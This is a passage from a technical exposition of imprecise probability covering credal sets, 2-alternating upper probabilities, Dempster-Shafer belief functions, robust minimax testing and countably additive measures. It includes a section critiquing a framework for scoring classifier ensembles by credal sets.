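Halpern shows that two credal sets have the same upper expectation exactly when they have the same closed convex hull. The closed convex hull of a set is the smallest closed convex set that contains it. The two-element set {p, q} and the whole segment between p and q therefore have the same upper expectation for every gamble.

### Events, gambles or sets of measures

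Researchers disagree about which of these objects a theory should start from. Events are more familiar and simpler to work with. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) treats lower probabilities of events as sufficient for its purposes and considers only credal sets that event bounds determine. Ordinary probability loses nothing by starting from events, because a single measure on events fixes every expectation, and every conditional probability given an event of positive probability. Walley suspects that researchers have paid so much attention to upper and lower probabilities because they carried over the habit of working with events uncritically. In Walley's experience, upper and lower probabilities are inadequate in most applications that begin with a set of measures or with qualitative judgements.

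Someone who begins with only a table of event bounds, by contrast, has no reason to prefer the segment to any other set with the same envelope. The core is the only choice that adds no information, and its upper expectation is the natural extension of the prices from tickets to all gambles. The objection to events applies to people who know more than the table contains and discard that extra knowledge.

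Many philosophers take the set of measures itself to be the state of belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Seamus Bradley contrasts this view with de Finetti's theory, in which a complete list of fair prices determines one probability measure. Several sets of measures can produce the same buying and selling prices, even when the prices cover all gambles, so on this view prices only partly determine the state of belief.

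Walley replies that the unrevealed part has no practical significance. On this view, a person who knows that the second toss is either always the same as the first or always the opposite should behave the same way as a person who knows nothing about how the tosses interact. The first person's set has two members and the second person's is the segment between them, but both sets lead to the same preferences between any two gambles.

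This is true of pairwise comparisons, but some decision rules compare all the options at once. One that Miranda lists, *E-admissibility*, permits an option if it has the highest expectation under at least one measure in the set. Suppose the options are a gamble that pays 4 on a and −1 otherwise, a gamble that pays −3 on a and 2 otherwise, and a sure payment of 0.6. With p and q as before, the expectations of the two gambles are 0 and 1 under p, and 1 and 0 under q, so the sure payment is not best under either measure. Under the average of p and q, both gambles have expectation 0.5 and the sure payment is best. E-admissibility therefore permits the sure payment when the set is the segment between p and q, but not when it is {p, q}. Whether convexity matters depends on which decision rule one accepts, and Walley's argument presupposes rules based on pairwise preference.

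Walley proposed a more detailed basic object than an upper expectation, a *set of desirable gambles*, which contains the gambles that the agent accepts. It must include every gamble that can win and cannot lose, exclude every gamble that can lose and cannot win, and be closed under addition and positive multiples. Each such set determines an upper expectation, but *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) explains that many sets determine the same upper expectation, and that these sets typically differ only on their boundaries, where the lower expectation is exactly 0.

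The boundary matters when the agent learns something that had lower probability 0. Suppose we learn in the coin example that the tosses agreed. The measure under which the tosses always differ gave this event probability 0, and every other measure on the segment makes two heads and two tails equally likely. The segment and its upper expectation don't determine whether the new probability of two heads should be 1/2 or entirely unknown. Walley describes two sets of desirable gambles that both produce this segment, one leading to 1/2 and the other to the whole range from 0 to 1.

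Another argument concerns people whose values are as unsettled as their probabilities. Suppose one adviser thinks rain more likely than not and prefers prize 1 to prize 2, while another thinks rain less likely than not and prefers prize 2 to prize 1. Both would rather receive prize 1 if it rains and prize 2 if it doesn't than the reverse, but they share no other preference. Walley proves that no set of measures combined with a set of utility functions yields only this preference, so a general theory of decision has to start from preferences. But Miranda notes that the more detailed theory of desirable gambles does not extend easily to unbounded payoffs and assumes that utility is linear, which often fails for large sums of money.

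### Envelopes of a classifier's predictions

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice. A Bayesian neural network makes predictions with many settings of its weights, and a *deep ensemble* consists of several independently trained networks, so both produce a list of probability vectors over the possible classes for each image. Other classifiers directly output a belief function or an interval for each class. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, convert all these outputs to credal sets so that one score can rank them.

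Given a list of probability vectors, the lower probability of a set of classes is the smallest probability that any vector on the list gives it. This function is a lower envelope, so it is coherent and there are no covering inequalities to check. Manchingal and colleagues justify requiring coherence with Walley's betting argument, then represent the prediction by the core of the envelope.

Suppose an ensemble has two networks, which predict p and q for some image. Both give class b at least as much probability as class a, and so does every average of the two. The core also contains (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which ranks a above b. The core therefore doesn't preserve the ranking that both networks give, which matters to a user who has to compare classes or whose loss depends on which mistake the classifier makes.

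This particular loss does not affect the score. The score is a distance from the truth plus λ times a measure of imprecision, where the user chooses the weight λ. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the closest measure in the credal set. When the true class is certain, a measure that gives it probability r is at distance −log r, so the smallest distance depends only on the upper probability of the true class, which is the same for the segment and the core.

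The imprecision term uses the *Möbius inverse*, which spreads a total mass of 1 over the sets of classes so that the lower probability of A is the sum of the masses of all subsets of A. The term adds up m(A)·log|A|, where m(A) is the mass of A and |A| is its number of classes. No mass is negative for the two-network ensemble, but, as Miranda explains, the masses are all non-negative only when the lower probability is a belief function. Manchingal and colleagues set negative masses to zero and describe this as ensuring coherence, but the envelope is already coherent, and the change produces a different function.

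An example from Miranda's lecture shows the size of the effect. Three networks predict (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Each single class and each pair of classes has mass 0.2, and the set of all three has mass −0.2. Replacing −0.2 with zero leaves a total of 1.2. After we rescale the masses to total 1, the upper probability of each class is 0.5, although no network gave any class more than 0.4. The imprecision term rises from about 0.20 to 0.35. Differences of this size could affect a ranking. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the deep ensemble ranked first among the imprecise models for every λ from 0.1 to 0.9. At λ = 1 a network that predicts belief functions overtook it, and the three best average scores were 0.407, 0.409 and 0.415.

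The number of events is also a practical problem. With 100 classes there are 2¹⁰⁰ events, so Manchingal and colleagues use a clustering method to select a fixed number of them and compute lower probabilities only for those. Keeping the probability vectors would avoid both problems. The deep ensemble in their experiments has 15 members, so an image with ten possible classes needs 150 numbers, compared with 1,022 for all events other than the impossible and the certain one. The upper expectation of any gamble is then the largest of 15 averages. However, storing lower probabilities of events also works for classifiers that output a belief function, which have no list of vectors to keep.

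## Set functions that pass a simpler test

Belief functions belong to a large class of models for which nobody needs to check the covering condition, because a simpler inequality implies it. Let v be a function with v(∅) = 0, v(Ω) = 1 and no value above 1. It is *2-alternating* if

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B.

The simple inequalities are the cases in which A and B are disjoint or have union Ω. On three states, as noted earlier, these are the only cases that matter, so the 2-alternating functions are exactly the upper probabilities. On larger spaces the inequality also applies to overlapping events whose union is not Ω. The lower function of a 2-alternating v is supermodular, or *2-monotone*.

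A 2-alternating function is monotone, by the argument used earlier for exact covers. The inequality also means that the increment v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) from adding a state x to a set S never increases as S gets larger.

### Ordering the states

On a finite space, every 2-alternating function is an upper probability. The proof extends the construction used earlier for three states. List the states in any order x₁, …, x_N, let Sᵢ be the set of the first i states, and define

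P(xᵢ) = v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁).

These numbers are non-negative because v is monotone, and they add up to v(Ω) − v(∅) = 1. The measure P equals v on every Sᵢ, since the differences telescope.

To see that P lies below v, take any event B and a state xᵢ in B. The set B ∩ Sᵢ₋₁ is contained in Sᵢ₋₁, so xᵢ adds at least as much to the first set as to the second:

P(xᵢ) ≤ v(B ∩ Sᵢ) − v(B ∩ Sᵢ₋₁).

For a state outside B the right side is 0. Summing over all the states gives P(B) ≤ v(B), so P is in the core. For any event A, listing the states of A first gives a measure with P(A) = v(A).

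In the bag of marbles, the order blue, red, yellow gives blue 0.7, red 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and yellow 0. The other two orders with blue before yellow give the same measure. The three orders with yellow before blue give red 0.3, blue 0 and yellow 0.7. These two measures are the ends of the segment that describes the bag. Škulj recounts that, in general, every corner of the core of a 2-alternating function comes from some order of the states, so the core has at most N! corners.

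The inequality holds for all events if it holds for every pair S ∪ {x} and S ∪ {y}, where x and y are distinct states outside S, because the general case follows by adding states one at a time. With N states, this leaves N(N − 1)/2 · 2^(N−2) inequalities to check, which is 24 for four states and 80 for five, compared with 44 and 280 facets for exact games.

The construction also gives upper expectations without a linear programme. A gamble that pays 10 if the marble is blue, 4 if it is red and nothing if it is yellow is the same as 6 tickets on blue plus 4 tickets on "red or blue", so its expectation under any measure in the core is at most 6·0.7 + 4·1 = 8.2. The measure from the order blue, red, yellow equals v on both events, so the upper expectation is exactly 8.2. The general formula, with the states ordered from highest payoff to lowest, is the *Choquet integral*.

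### Envelopes that fail the test

The envelope of four measures on the states a, b, c and d is an upper probability by construction, but it is not 2-alternating. For the events {a, b} and {b, c},

v(abc) + v(b) = 3/4 + 3/8 = 9/8, whereas v(ab) + v(bc) = 1.

If a measure μ in the core gave both {b} and {a, b, c} their upper probabilities, then μ(ab) + μ(bc) would equal 9/8, which is impossible given the bounds on the two pairs. The same reasoning works for any events. On a finite space, an upper probability is 2-alternating exactly when, for every two nested events, some measure in the core gives both their upper probabilities.

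Walley's example of two tosses of a fair coin, with an unknown connection between them, is more natural. "Heads on the first toss" and "heads on the second toss" each have upper probability 1/2. Their intersection, "two heads", has upper probability 1/2, which it reaches if the tosses always agree. Their union, "at least one head", has upper probability 1, which it reaches if they always differ. The upper probabilities of the union and intersection therefore sum to 3/2, while those of the two original events sum to 1. Every measure in the set gives the number of heads an expectation of 1, but the Choquet integral gives an upper expectation of 3/2 and a lower one of 1/2.

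On an infinite space, a function of length can be an upper probability without being 2-alternating. If v(A) = F(length of A), then v is 2-alternating exactly when F is concave, because two events of length u + h can have an intersection of length u and a union of length u + 2h. The earlier function, with values 1/2, 2/3 and 1 at lengths 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, is an upper probability, but it is not 2-alternating because 1/2 + 1 is greater than 2/3 + 2/3.

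### Multivalued mappings and the theory of evidence

Dempster's 1967 paper starts with an ordinary probability measure on a space X and a mapping that sends each point x to a non-empty set Γ(x) of states in Ω. If x occurs, the true state is somewhere in Γ(x), and the model does not specify where. Let m(B) be the probability that Γ(x) = B. On a finite Ω, this gives the functions

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all B that meet A,

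Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all B contained in A.

Bel is a belief function, and its dual Pl is called a *plausibility function*. The marble bag has m({red}) = 0.3 and m({blue, yellow}) = 0.7. In an example from Suppes and Zanotti (1977), *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities*, someone tosses a new coin and a badly worn one and counts the heads, but can misread the worn coin. If the new coin lands heads, the true count is 1 or 2, and if it lands tails, the count is 0 or 1. With fair coins, {1, 2} and {0, 1} each have mass 1/2. A count of 2 then has plausibility 1/2 and belief 0, and a count of 1 has plausibility 1 and belief 0. Suppes and Zanotti remark that a strict Bayesian would remove the indeterminacy by assigning a probability to misreading the coin.

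Every plausibility function is 2-alternating, which can be checked one set B at a time. If B meets A ∩ C, it also meets A, C and A ∪ C, so it contributes m(B) to all four terms. If B meets the union but not the intersection, it meets at least one of A and C. Either way, B contributes no more to the union and intersection terms together than to the A and C terms together. For a plausibility function, the ordering construction gives each mass m(B) to the state of B that comes first in the order.

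Suppes and Zanotti state a converse, by which the functions that arise from multivalued mappings are exactly those that satisfy the inclusion-exclusion inequalities for every number of events. This condition is stronger than the inequality for two events. The envelope of the three networks that predicted (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and its rearrangements is 2-alternating, because there are only three classes, but one of its masses is −0.2, so it does not arise from a multivalued mapping.

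Shafer's 1976 book gave the numbers another meaning. In Shafer's theory, m(B) measures the part of someone's evidence that supports B and no smaller set, and Bel(A) is a degree of belief, which need not be a bound on an unknown probability. The difference affects conclusions when new information arrives. Suppose we learn that the two coins did not both land heads. One measure in the core gives a count of 0 and a count of 2 probability 1/2 each, and conditioning it on the news makes 0 certain. Another gives 0 no probability at all. Updating every measure therefore leaves the probability of 0 anywhere between 0 and 1. Dempster's rule divides plausibilities instead and gives

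Pl({0}) / Pl({0, 1}) = (1/2)/1 = 1/2

as the new upper value. Both this rule and a similar one that divides lower values turn a plausibility function into another plausibility function. Suppes and Zanotti nevertheless found no clear and intuitively appealing principles behind Dempster's rule.

A possibility measure sets v(A) to the largest π(x) among the states x in A. It is a plausibility function whose sets B are nested. The first expert in the earlier example assigned 1, 0.3 and 0.5 to states 1, 2 and 3. The corresponding masses are 0.5 on {1}, 0.2 on {1, 3} and 0.3 on all three states. State 3 lies in the last two sets, so its plausibility is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The 2-alternating inequality holds because v(A ∪ B) equals the larger of v(A) and v(B), and v(A ∩ B) is at most the smaller.

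### Neighbourhoods of a single measure

Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when a model is slightly wrong, supplies more examples. Suppose a statistician trusts a measure P₀ but thinks that a fraction ε of the observations may come from an unknown source Q. The *contamination neighbourhood* of P₀ contains all measures (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, and its upper probability is (1 − ε)P₀(A) + ε for every non-empty A. This is a plausibility function with mass ε on the whole of Ω. The *total variation neighbourhood* contains the measures that differ from P₀ by at most δ on every event. In a 1986 paper on robust testing, Buja combines the two into a neighbourhood with upper probability min((1 − ε)P₀(A) + ε + δ, 1).

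These are all *nearly-linear* models, the family that Corsato and colleagues introduced. For events other than ∅ and Ω, a nearly-linear upper probability is b·P₀(A) + c with b > 0, cut off at 0 and 1.

| Model | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| contamination | 1 − ε | ε |
| total variation | 1 | δ |
| Buja's combination | 1 − ε | ε + δ |
| bookmaker's proportional mark-up | 1 + δ | 0 |

Every row has c ≥ 0 and b + c ≥ 1, and these conditions make v 2-alternating. The formula min(b·u + c, 1) is concave in u. The probabilities of A ∪ B and A ∩ B have the same sum as those of A and B but are at least as far apart, so a concave function gives them a smaller or equal total. If A and B are nonempty, setting v(∅) to 0 instead of c can only lower that total.

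A bookmaker with negative c underprices unlikely events and gives away tickets on events with P₀(A) ≤ −c/b. These prices can be incoherent. With b = 3, c = −1/2 and five equally likely states, a ticket on one state costs 3/5 − 1/2 = 0.1, so a customer can buy all five for 0.5 and collect 1. With the same b and c but three equally likely states, each single state costs 1/2 and each pair costs 1, and the prices are coherent.

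Corsato and colleagues prove that for negative c, where they also assume b + 2c ≥ 1, subadditivity decides the matter: v is coherent if and only if it is subadditive, and it is then also 2-alternating. On a finite space the reason is that subadditivity leaves very few possible values. Suppose two disjoint events A and B have positive values but v(A ∪ B) is less than 1. Then no cut-off applies, and

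v(A ∪ B) = b·P₀(A) + b·P₀(B) + c = v(A) + v(B) − c,

which exceeds v(A) + v(B). Subadditivity therefore forces v(A ∪ B) = 1. It also gives value 0 to any event made up of states with value 0. An event that contains exactly one state x of positive value has the value v({x}), and an event that contains two or more such states has the value 1.

The 2-alternating inequality follows by counting these positive states in A ∩ B. If there are none, v(A ∩ B) = 0 and the inequality reduces to subadditivity. If x is the only one and A ∪ B contains no others, all four events in the inequality have the value v({x}). If x is the only one but A ∪ B contains another, then one of A and B has the value 1 and the other has at least the value v({x}). If there are two or more, all four values are 1.

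Subadditivity does not decide coherence for every nearly-linear model. When c > 0, b + c < 1 and b + 2c ≥ 1, v is subadditive, but two events other than Ω that cover Ω and overlap have

v(C) + v(D) = b + b·P₀(C ∩ D) + 2c, which is less than 1 + v(C ∩ D).

With three or more states such events always exist, so the model is never coherent there.

### Minimax tests

Statisticians value 2-alternating functions more for their role in hypothesis testing than for ease of calculation. Suppose we observe one outcome x and have to choose between two hypotheses. If each hypothesis is a single measure, q₀ or q₁, the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the best test. It rejects q₀ when the *likelihood ratio* q₁(x)/q₀(x) exceeds a threshold, with a random choice at the threshold if necessary. If the hypotheses are credal sets M₀ and M₁, a *minimax test* of level α rejects M₀ with probability at most α under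 every measure in M₀, and makes the smallest probability of rejection under M₁ as large as possible. Finding such a test looks much harder, since the sets may contain infinitely many measures.

Huber and Strassen (1973) proved in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* that testing a set of probability measures M₀ against another set M₁ reduces to testing one measure against another if both sets are cores of 2-alternating functions. On infinite spaces, their result also assumes a continuity condition. Under these conditions there is a *least favourable pair*, q₀ from M₀ and q₁ from M₁, for which the ordinary likelihood-ratio tests are minimax at every level for testing M₀ against M₁.

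For an example, let there be three outcomes, with P₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under one hypothesis and P₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) under the other, and let each be contaminated with ε = 0.1. The least favourable pair uses the contamination to make the hypotheses as similar as possible. All of it goes to outcome 3 under the first hypothesis and to outcome 1 under the second, so

q₀ = (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) and q₁ = (0.19, 0.27, 0.54).

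The likelihood ratios are about 0.35, 1 and 2.84. A likelihood-ratio test rejects on {3} or on {2, 3}, depending on the threshold. Under the first hypothesis, these events have upper probabilities 0.19 and 0.46, and q₀ attains both. Under the second, their lower probabilities are 0.54 and 0.81, and q₁ attains both. So the test performs at least as well under every other pair of measures from the two hypotheses as it does under q₀ and q₁. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test of the same level performs better under q₀ and q₁.

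The uncontaminated ratios are 1/6, 1 and 6. The test thus gives outcome 3 less than half its former weight, which limits the damage a stray observation can do. *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability* (Augustin, 1999) explains that the pair remains least favourable for any number of independent observations. The statistician can therefore multiply the reduced ratios.

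The rejection events for different thresholds are nested, and q₀ has to attain the upper probability of all of them at once. If the function is 2-alternating, the ordering construction provides such a measure for every chain of events. For the two tosses of the coin, different measures maximize the probabilities of "two heads" and "at least one head", so a test that rejects on the first event at a strict level and on the second at a lenient level has no single worst case.

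Huber and Strassen showed that on finite spaces the condition is also necessary in this sense. Lembcke (1988) proved the general version in *The Necessity of Strongly Subadditive Capacities for Neyman-Pearson Minimax Tests*, where "strongly subadditive" means 2-alternating. Let M be a set of probability measures on a space such as the real line, compact in the usual topology for such measures. Suppose that for every measure Q, M contains a measure P whose likelihood-ratio tests against Q are minimax for M against Q at all levels. Then the upper probability of M is 2-alternating, and M is the entire core of that upper probability. Bednarski (1982) had found a closely related converse.

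Augustin objects that researchers misread these theorems as confining minimax testing to 2-alternating functions. The theorems require a least favourable measure for *every* alternative Q, a premise Augustin calls artificial, since a statistician usually faces one testing problem at a time. For example, one hypothesis might be that an observation is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean between −1 and 0, and the other that its mean is between 1 and 2. According to Augustin, upper probabilities built from such intervals of normal distributions are not 2-alternating. But the distributions with means 0 and 1, the closest members of the two sets, are still a least favourable pair.

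Even when no pair is least favourable at every level, there is usually one for any fixed level. Augustin proves this under a continuity condition, without assuming the 2-alternating inequality. However, such a pair is not known to remain least favourable when the observation is repeated, so repeated experiments may need a new calculation.

### Whether to require the condition

*Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs* (Augustin, 1999) quotes opposing views of the 2-alternating property. Huber called it crucial "to obtain a neat theory", while Walley, in a 1981 report, found no "'rationality' argument for 2-monotonicity, beyond its computational convenience".

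Betting prices show why Walley could find none. In the four-state envelope, a ticket on {a, b, c} and a ticket on {b} cost 9/8 together. Tickets on {a, b} and {b, c} pay the same total in every state and cost only 1, so a customer who wants the first two will buy the other two instead. Unlike in the function w, neither of the first two tickets is overpriced on its own, because no combination of purchases yields a ticket on {a, b, c} for less than 3/4 or one on {b} for less than 3/8. Each price is the highest probability that any measure in the set gives the event. No single measure gives both events their highest probabilities, so the agent can sell the pair at a discount. If the prices are 2-alternating, there are no such discounts on nested events. Corsato and colleagues note that this property, *comonotone additivity*, matters in fields such as risk measurement. Coherence does not require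 it.

The condition also excludes many ordinary states of information. Walley reports that most of the coherent lower probabilities met in applications violate it, and Suppes and Zanotti write that the upper and lower probabilities in Suppes's theory of approximate measurement generally do too. The football match is a case in point. With three results the subject's upper probabilities are automatically 2-alternating. Walley then separates scoring draws from goalless ones and adds the judgement that "a scoring draw or a loss" is at least as probable as a win. The set of measures now has four corners:

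| Win | Scoring draw | Goalless draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

"A win or a goalless draw" has upper probability 2/3 and "a draw" has 1/2, for a total of 7/6. Their union, "not a loss", has upper probability 1 and their intersection, a goalless draw, has 1/3, for a total of 4/3. The second total is larger, so this upper probability is not 2-alternating. Walley adds that judgements of this kind become less likely to give a 2-alternating function as the number of possible results grows.

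A user who needs the convenient calculations can replace an upper probability with a larger 2-alternating one. The new core contains the old one, so the replacement loses some information but adds none. *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities* (Montes, Miranda and Vicig, 2018) uses linear programming to find a replacement that changes the values least in total. Its first example is the envelope of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), which is the coin example with the states renamed. The upper probabilities of "two heads" and "at least one head" total 3/2, so a 2-alternating replacement must raise the total of the upper probabilities of heads on the two tosses from 1 to at least 3/2. The same holds for tails. One of the best replacements lets the probability of heads on each toss range from 0.25 to 0.75. Another, with the same total change, gives one toss the range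 from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither replacement preserves the fact that both tosses are fair, which was all that was known in the original example.

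## Infinite state spaces and countably additive measures

On infinite spaces, Huber and Strassen needed a continuity condition for their theorem on minimax tests, but the covering theorem holds on any algebra without one. However, the covering theorem guarantees only finitely additive measures, while most of probability theory uses countably additive ones, whose addition rule extends to infinite sequences of disjoint events. A finitely additive probability measure μ is countably additive exactly when μ(Aᵢ) tends to 0 for every decreasing sequence of events A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … with empty intersection. On an infinite algebra, a function can satisfy every covering inequality even though no countably additive probability measure lies below it.

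### Finite and infinite sets of numbers

Let the states be the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, let every subset be an event, and let v(A) be 1 if A is infinite and 0 if A is finite.

To check the covering condition, let A₁, …, Aₘ be an (n,k)-cover of A, and let r be the number of infinite events among them, so v(A₁) + … + v(Aₘ) = r. Let F be the union of the finite events, which is itself finite. Any number outside F lies in at least k of the events, all of them infinite, so r ≥ k. If A is finite, then v(A) = 0 and the covering inequality is r ≥ k. If A is infinite, some member of A lies outside F and belongs to at least n + k infinite events, so r ≥ n + k, as the inequality requires.

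The core of v consists of all finitely additive probability measures that give every finite set probability 0. To find one that gives an infinite set A probability 1, list the members of A as a₁, a₂, … and, for each event B, let sᵢ(B) be the share of a₁, …, aᵢ that lies in B. The Hahn-Banach theorem extends the ordinary limit to a linear function on all bounded sequences that never exceeds the limit superior. Let μ(B) be the value of this function at the sequence s₁(B), s₂(B), …. Then μ is finitely additive and gives A probability 1 and every finite set probability 0. If A contains all the numbers, listed in increasing order, μ gives the even numbers probability 1/2.

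A countably additive measure below v would give each number probability 0, so its total would be 0 + 0 + … = 0 instead of 1.

Stricter inequalities about finitely many events would not exclude v. It satisfies v(A ∪ B) = max(v(A), v(B)), which makes it 2-alternating. On a finite space, only possibility measures have this property. On infinite spaces, as Miranda explains, possibility measures must also satisfy the corresponding rule for unions of arbitrarily many events. The function v violates that rule because each single number has value 0 and their union has value 1.

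In betting terms, the agent gives away tickets on single numbers. A customer who took all of them would always receive 1, but no finite set of them guarantees a payment. The agent avoids sure loss because the definition of sure loss allows only finitely many tickets.

### Infinite lists of events

Requiring the covering inequality for infinite lists too would exclude v, because the singletons cover the whole space once and their values under v sum to 0. But this stronger condition does not guarantee a countably additive probability measure below the function in general. Let u(A) be 0 if A is empty, 1/2 if A is finite and not empty, and 1 if A is infinite. This u is the average of v and the function that gives every non-empty event 1. Both are upper probabilities, and averaging one measure from each core shows that u is too. Infinite lists put no further constraint on u, because its values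 on infinitely many non-empty events sum to infinity. Yet no countably additive probability measure lies below u, because it would give {0, …, i} at most 1/2 for every i, and therefore give the whole space at most 1/2.

Bartl and Pintér (2022), in *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games*, reach the same conclusion for lower values. In their example the players are the natural numbers, and a group has value 1 if it leaves out at most one player and 0 otherwise. Every additive allocation in the core gives each player 0, so the core is the same as that of v and has no countably additive member. Checking infinite balanced collections does not show that such a member is missing. The weights on the groups that leave out one player total at most 1, because a high-numbered player belongs to groups carrying almost all of that weight.

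Their exact condition uses limits of finite purchases. In terms of upper probabilities, consider sequences of finite combinations of tickets and loans whose expected payoff tends to 1 under every countably additive probability measure. Some countably additive measure lies below the prices if and only if the net cost of such combinations never tends to a number below 1. The function u fails this condition because a ticket on {0, …, i} always costs 1/2, while its payoff tends to 1 in every state as i grows. The general statement replaces sequences by nets, which can have uncountably many terms. This condition is much harder to check than a list of inequalities.

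Yakar Kannai asked in 1992 when the core contains a countably additive measure, and when it contains no other measures. Bartl and Pintér took up the first question. For a function to be an upper probability of countably additive measures, it is not enough that its core contains one such measure, but its core can also contain measures that are not countably additive. For example, the function that gives every non-empty event 1 is the envelope of the point masses, which are countably additive, but its core also contains every measure in the core of v.

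### Continuity along sequences of events

Both v and u violate a condition that every envelope of countably additive measures satisfies: if A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ … have union A, the upper probabilities of the Aᵢ tend to that of A. This holds because, for any δ > 0, some measure in the set gives A a probability within δ of its upper probability. That measure's values on the Aᵢ tend to its value on A, so the upper probabilities of the Aᵢ are eventually within 2δ of that of A. The events {0, …, i} increase to the whole space, but v is 0 on all of them and u is 1/2.

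On the natural numbers, this condition is also sufficient for a 2-alternating function. For a finite event A, we list the members of A first and then all other numbers, and assign each number the amount by which adding it to those before it increases the function. By continuity, these amounts sum to 1. The earlier argument for ordered states shows that the resulting measure stays within the bounds on finite events, and taking limits extends this to infinite ones. The measure is countably additive and agrees with the function at A. The values of infinite events follow from those of their finite subsets.

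Continuity along decreasing sequences is a much stronger requirement. If an upper probability tends to 0 along every decreasing sequence of events with empty intersection, then so does every measure in its core, because the upper probability bounds it from above. Every measure in the core is therefore countably additive. Conversely, suppose that the upper probabilities of such a sequence A₁, A₂, … stay above some δ > 0. For each i, some measure in the core gives at least δ to Aᵢ, and hence to all the earlier events. A generalised limit of these measures lies in the core and gives every Aᵢ at least δ, so it is not countably additive.

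Any finite set of countably additive measures passes this test, and so does any upper probability of the form F(length) with F continuous at 0. A contamination neighbourhood fails it on any infinite space because every non-empty event has upper probability at least ε. The neighbourhood's upper probability is still the envelope of the measures (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ with Q countably additive.

Some standard theorems do not hold for models that fail the test. By Lusin's theorem, for any probability measure on a compact metric space and any Borel function, one can discard a set of arbitrarily small probability so that the function is continuous on the compact set that remains. Wiesel (2020), in *On a Lusin theorem for capacities*, proves that for subadditive set functions that are continuous along increasing sequences, the theorem holds exactly when they are also continuous along decreasing ones. The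 theorem fails for contamination on [0, 1]. The function that is 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere is discontinuous, so one has to discard a non-empty set, and every non-empty set has upper probability at least ε.

### Closed events in a compact space

Contamination on [0, 1] satisfies continuity if continuity is required only for closed events. The interval is *compact*, meaning that any collection of closed events with an empty intersection has a finite subcollection with an empty intersection. A decreasing sequence of non-empty closed events therefore always has a state in common. The real line is not compact, and continuity fails there even for closed events. The events [i, ∞) have no common state, but under contamination their upper probability never falls below ε.

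The main theorem of this type is due to Flemming Topsøe. König (2000), in *Upper envelopes of inner premeasures*, quotes it in the following form. Let X be a Hausdorff space, in which any two points have disjoint open neighbourhoods, and let β assign a finite, non-negative number to every compact subset of X. Suppose that

- β(∅) = 0, and β is increasing,
- β(A ∪ B) + β(A ∩ B) ≤ β(A) + β(B) for all compact A and B,
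- for every compact A and every ε > 0, some open set U containing A satisfies β(K) < β(A) + ε for all compact K inside U.

Then for every compact set A there is a Radon measure φ such that φ(A) = β(A) and φ is at most β on every compact set. A Radon measure is a countably additive measure on the Borel sets that is finite on compact sets and whose value on any Borel set is the supremum of its values on that set's compact subsets.

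This theorem does not fix φ(X). König proves a stronger version, in which a single φ equals β on every set in a chain of compact sets. If X is compact and β(X) = 1, applying this version to the chain consisting of A and X gives a probability measure that equals β on A. Extending β to each Borel event by taking the supremum of β over the event's compact subsets gives the upper probability of a set of countably additive measures.

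On a compact space, the covering condition for closed events can replace the 2-alternating inequality when a measure has to equal v on only one event. Let v satisfy the axioms of the covering theorem for closed events, together with the third condition above. The proof of the covering theorem, with only closed events on the lists, gives for each closed A a finitely additive λ that is at most v on closed events and equal to v on A. Let Λ(f) be the expectation of a continuous function f under λ. By the Riesz representation theorem, some regular, countably additive probability measure μ gives every continuous function the same expectation. For closed K, μ(K) is the infimum of Λ(f) over all non-negative continuous f that are at least 1 on K.

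- Every such f has Λ(f) ≥ λ(K), so μ(K) ≥ λ(K). In particular, μ(A) ≥ v(A).
- Given a closed K and ε > 0, choose U as in the third condition. Some continuous f with values between 0 and 1 equals 1 on K and 0 outside a closed set C inside U. Therefore μ(K) ≤ Λ(f) ≤ λ(C) ≤ v(C) < v(K) + ε.

So μ is at most v on closed events and equals v on A.

The Riesz theorem relies on the compactness of the state space. Let continuous functions f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … decrease to 0 in every state. For any δ > 0, the closed events on which fᵢ ≥ δ decrease and have no common state, so by compactness one of them is empty. From that point on, Λ(fᵢ) is at most δ. The expectations Λ(fᵢ) therefore converge to 0 even when λ is not countably additive.

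For example, the natural numbers form a compact space when they are arranged so that 1, 2, 3, … converge to 0, as the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, … do. If λ gives every finite set probability 0, the expectation of a continuous f is f(0), because for every δ > 0, f is within δ of f(0) at all but finitely many numbers. The measure μ is then the point mass at 0, even though λ({0}) = 0. So μ violates the bound v({0}) = 0, which is possible because v is not continuous along decreasing closed events. The events {0, i, i + 1, …} decrease to {0}, but v gives each of them the value 1.

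Huber and Strassen assume continuity along decreasing closed events on a complete separable metric space. Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, describes this assumption as equivalent to compactness of the credal set, and notes that it excludes contamination and total variation neighbourhoods on spaces such as the real line. Buja therefore changes the topology. By a theorem of Kuratowski, every such space can be given a compact metric with the same Borel events, as with the rearranged natural numbers. The upper probability of a contamination neighbourhood is discontinuous only along sequences that decrease to ∅, and no sequence of non-empty closed events does that in a compact space, so the testing theorem applies. Changing the topology does not help with v, because countable additivity does not depend on the topology.

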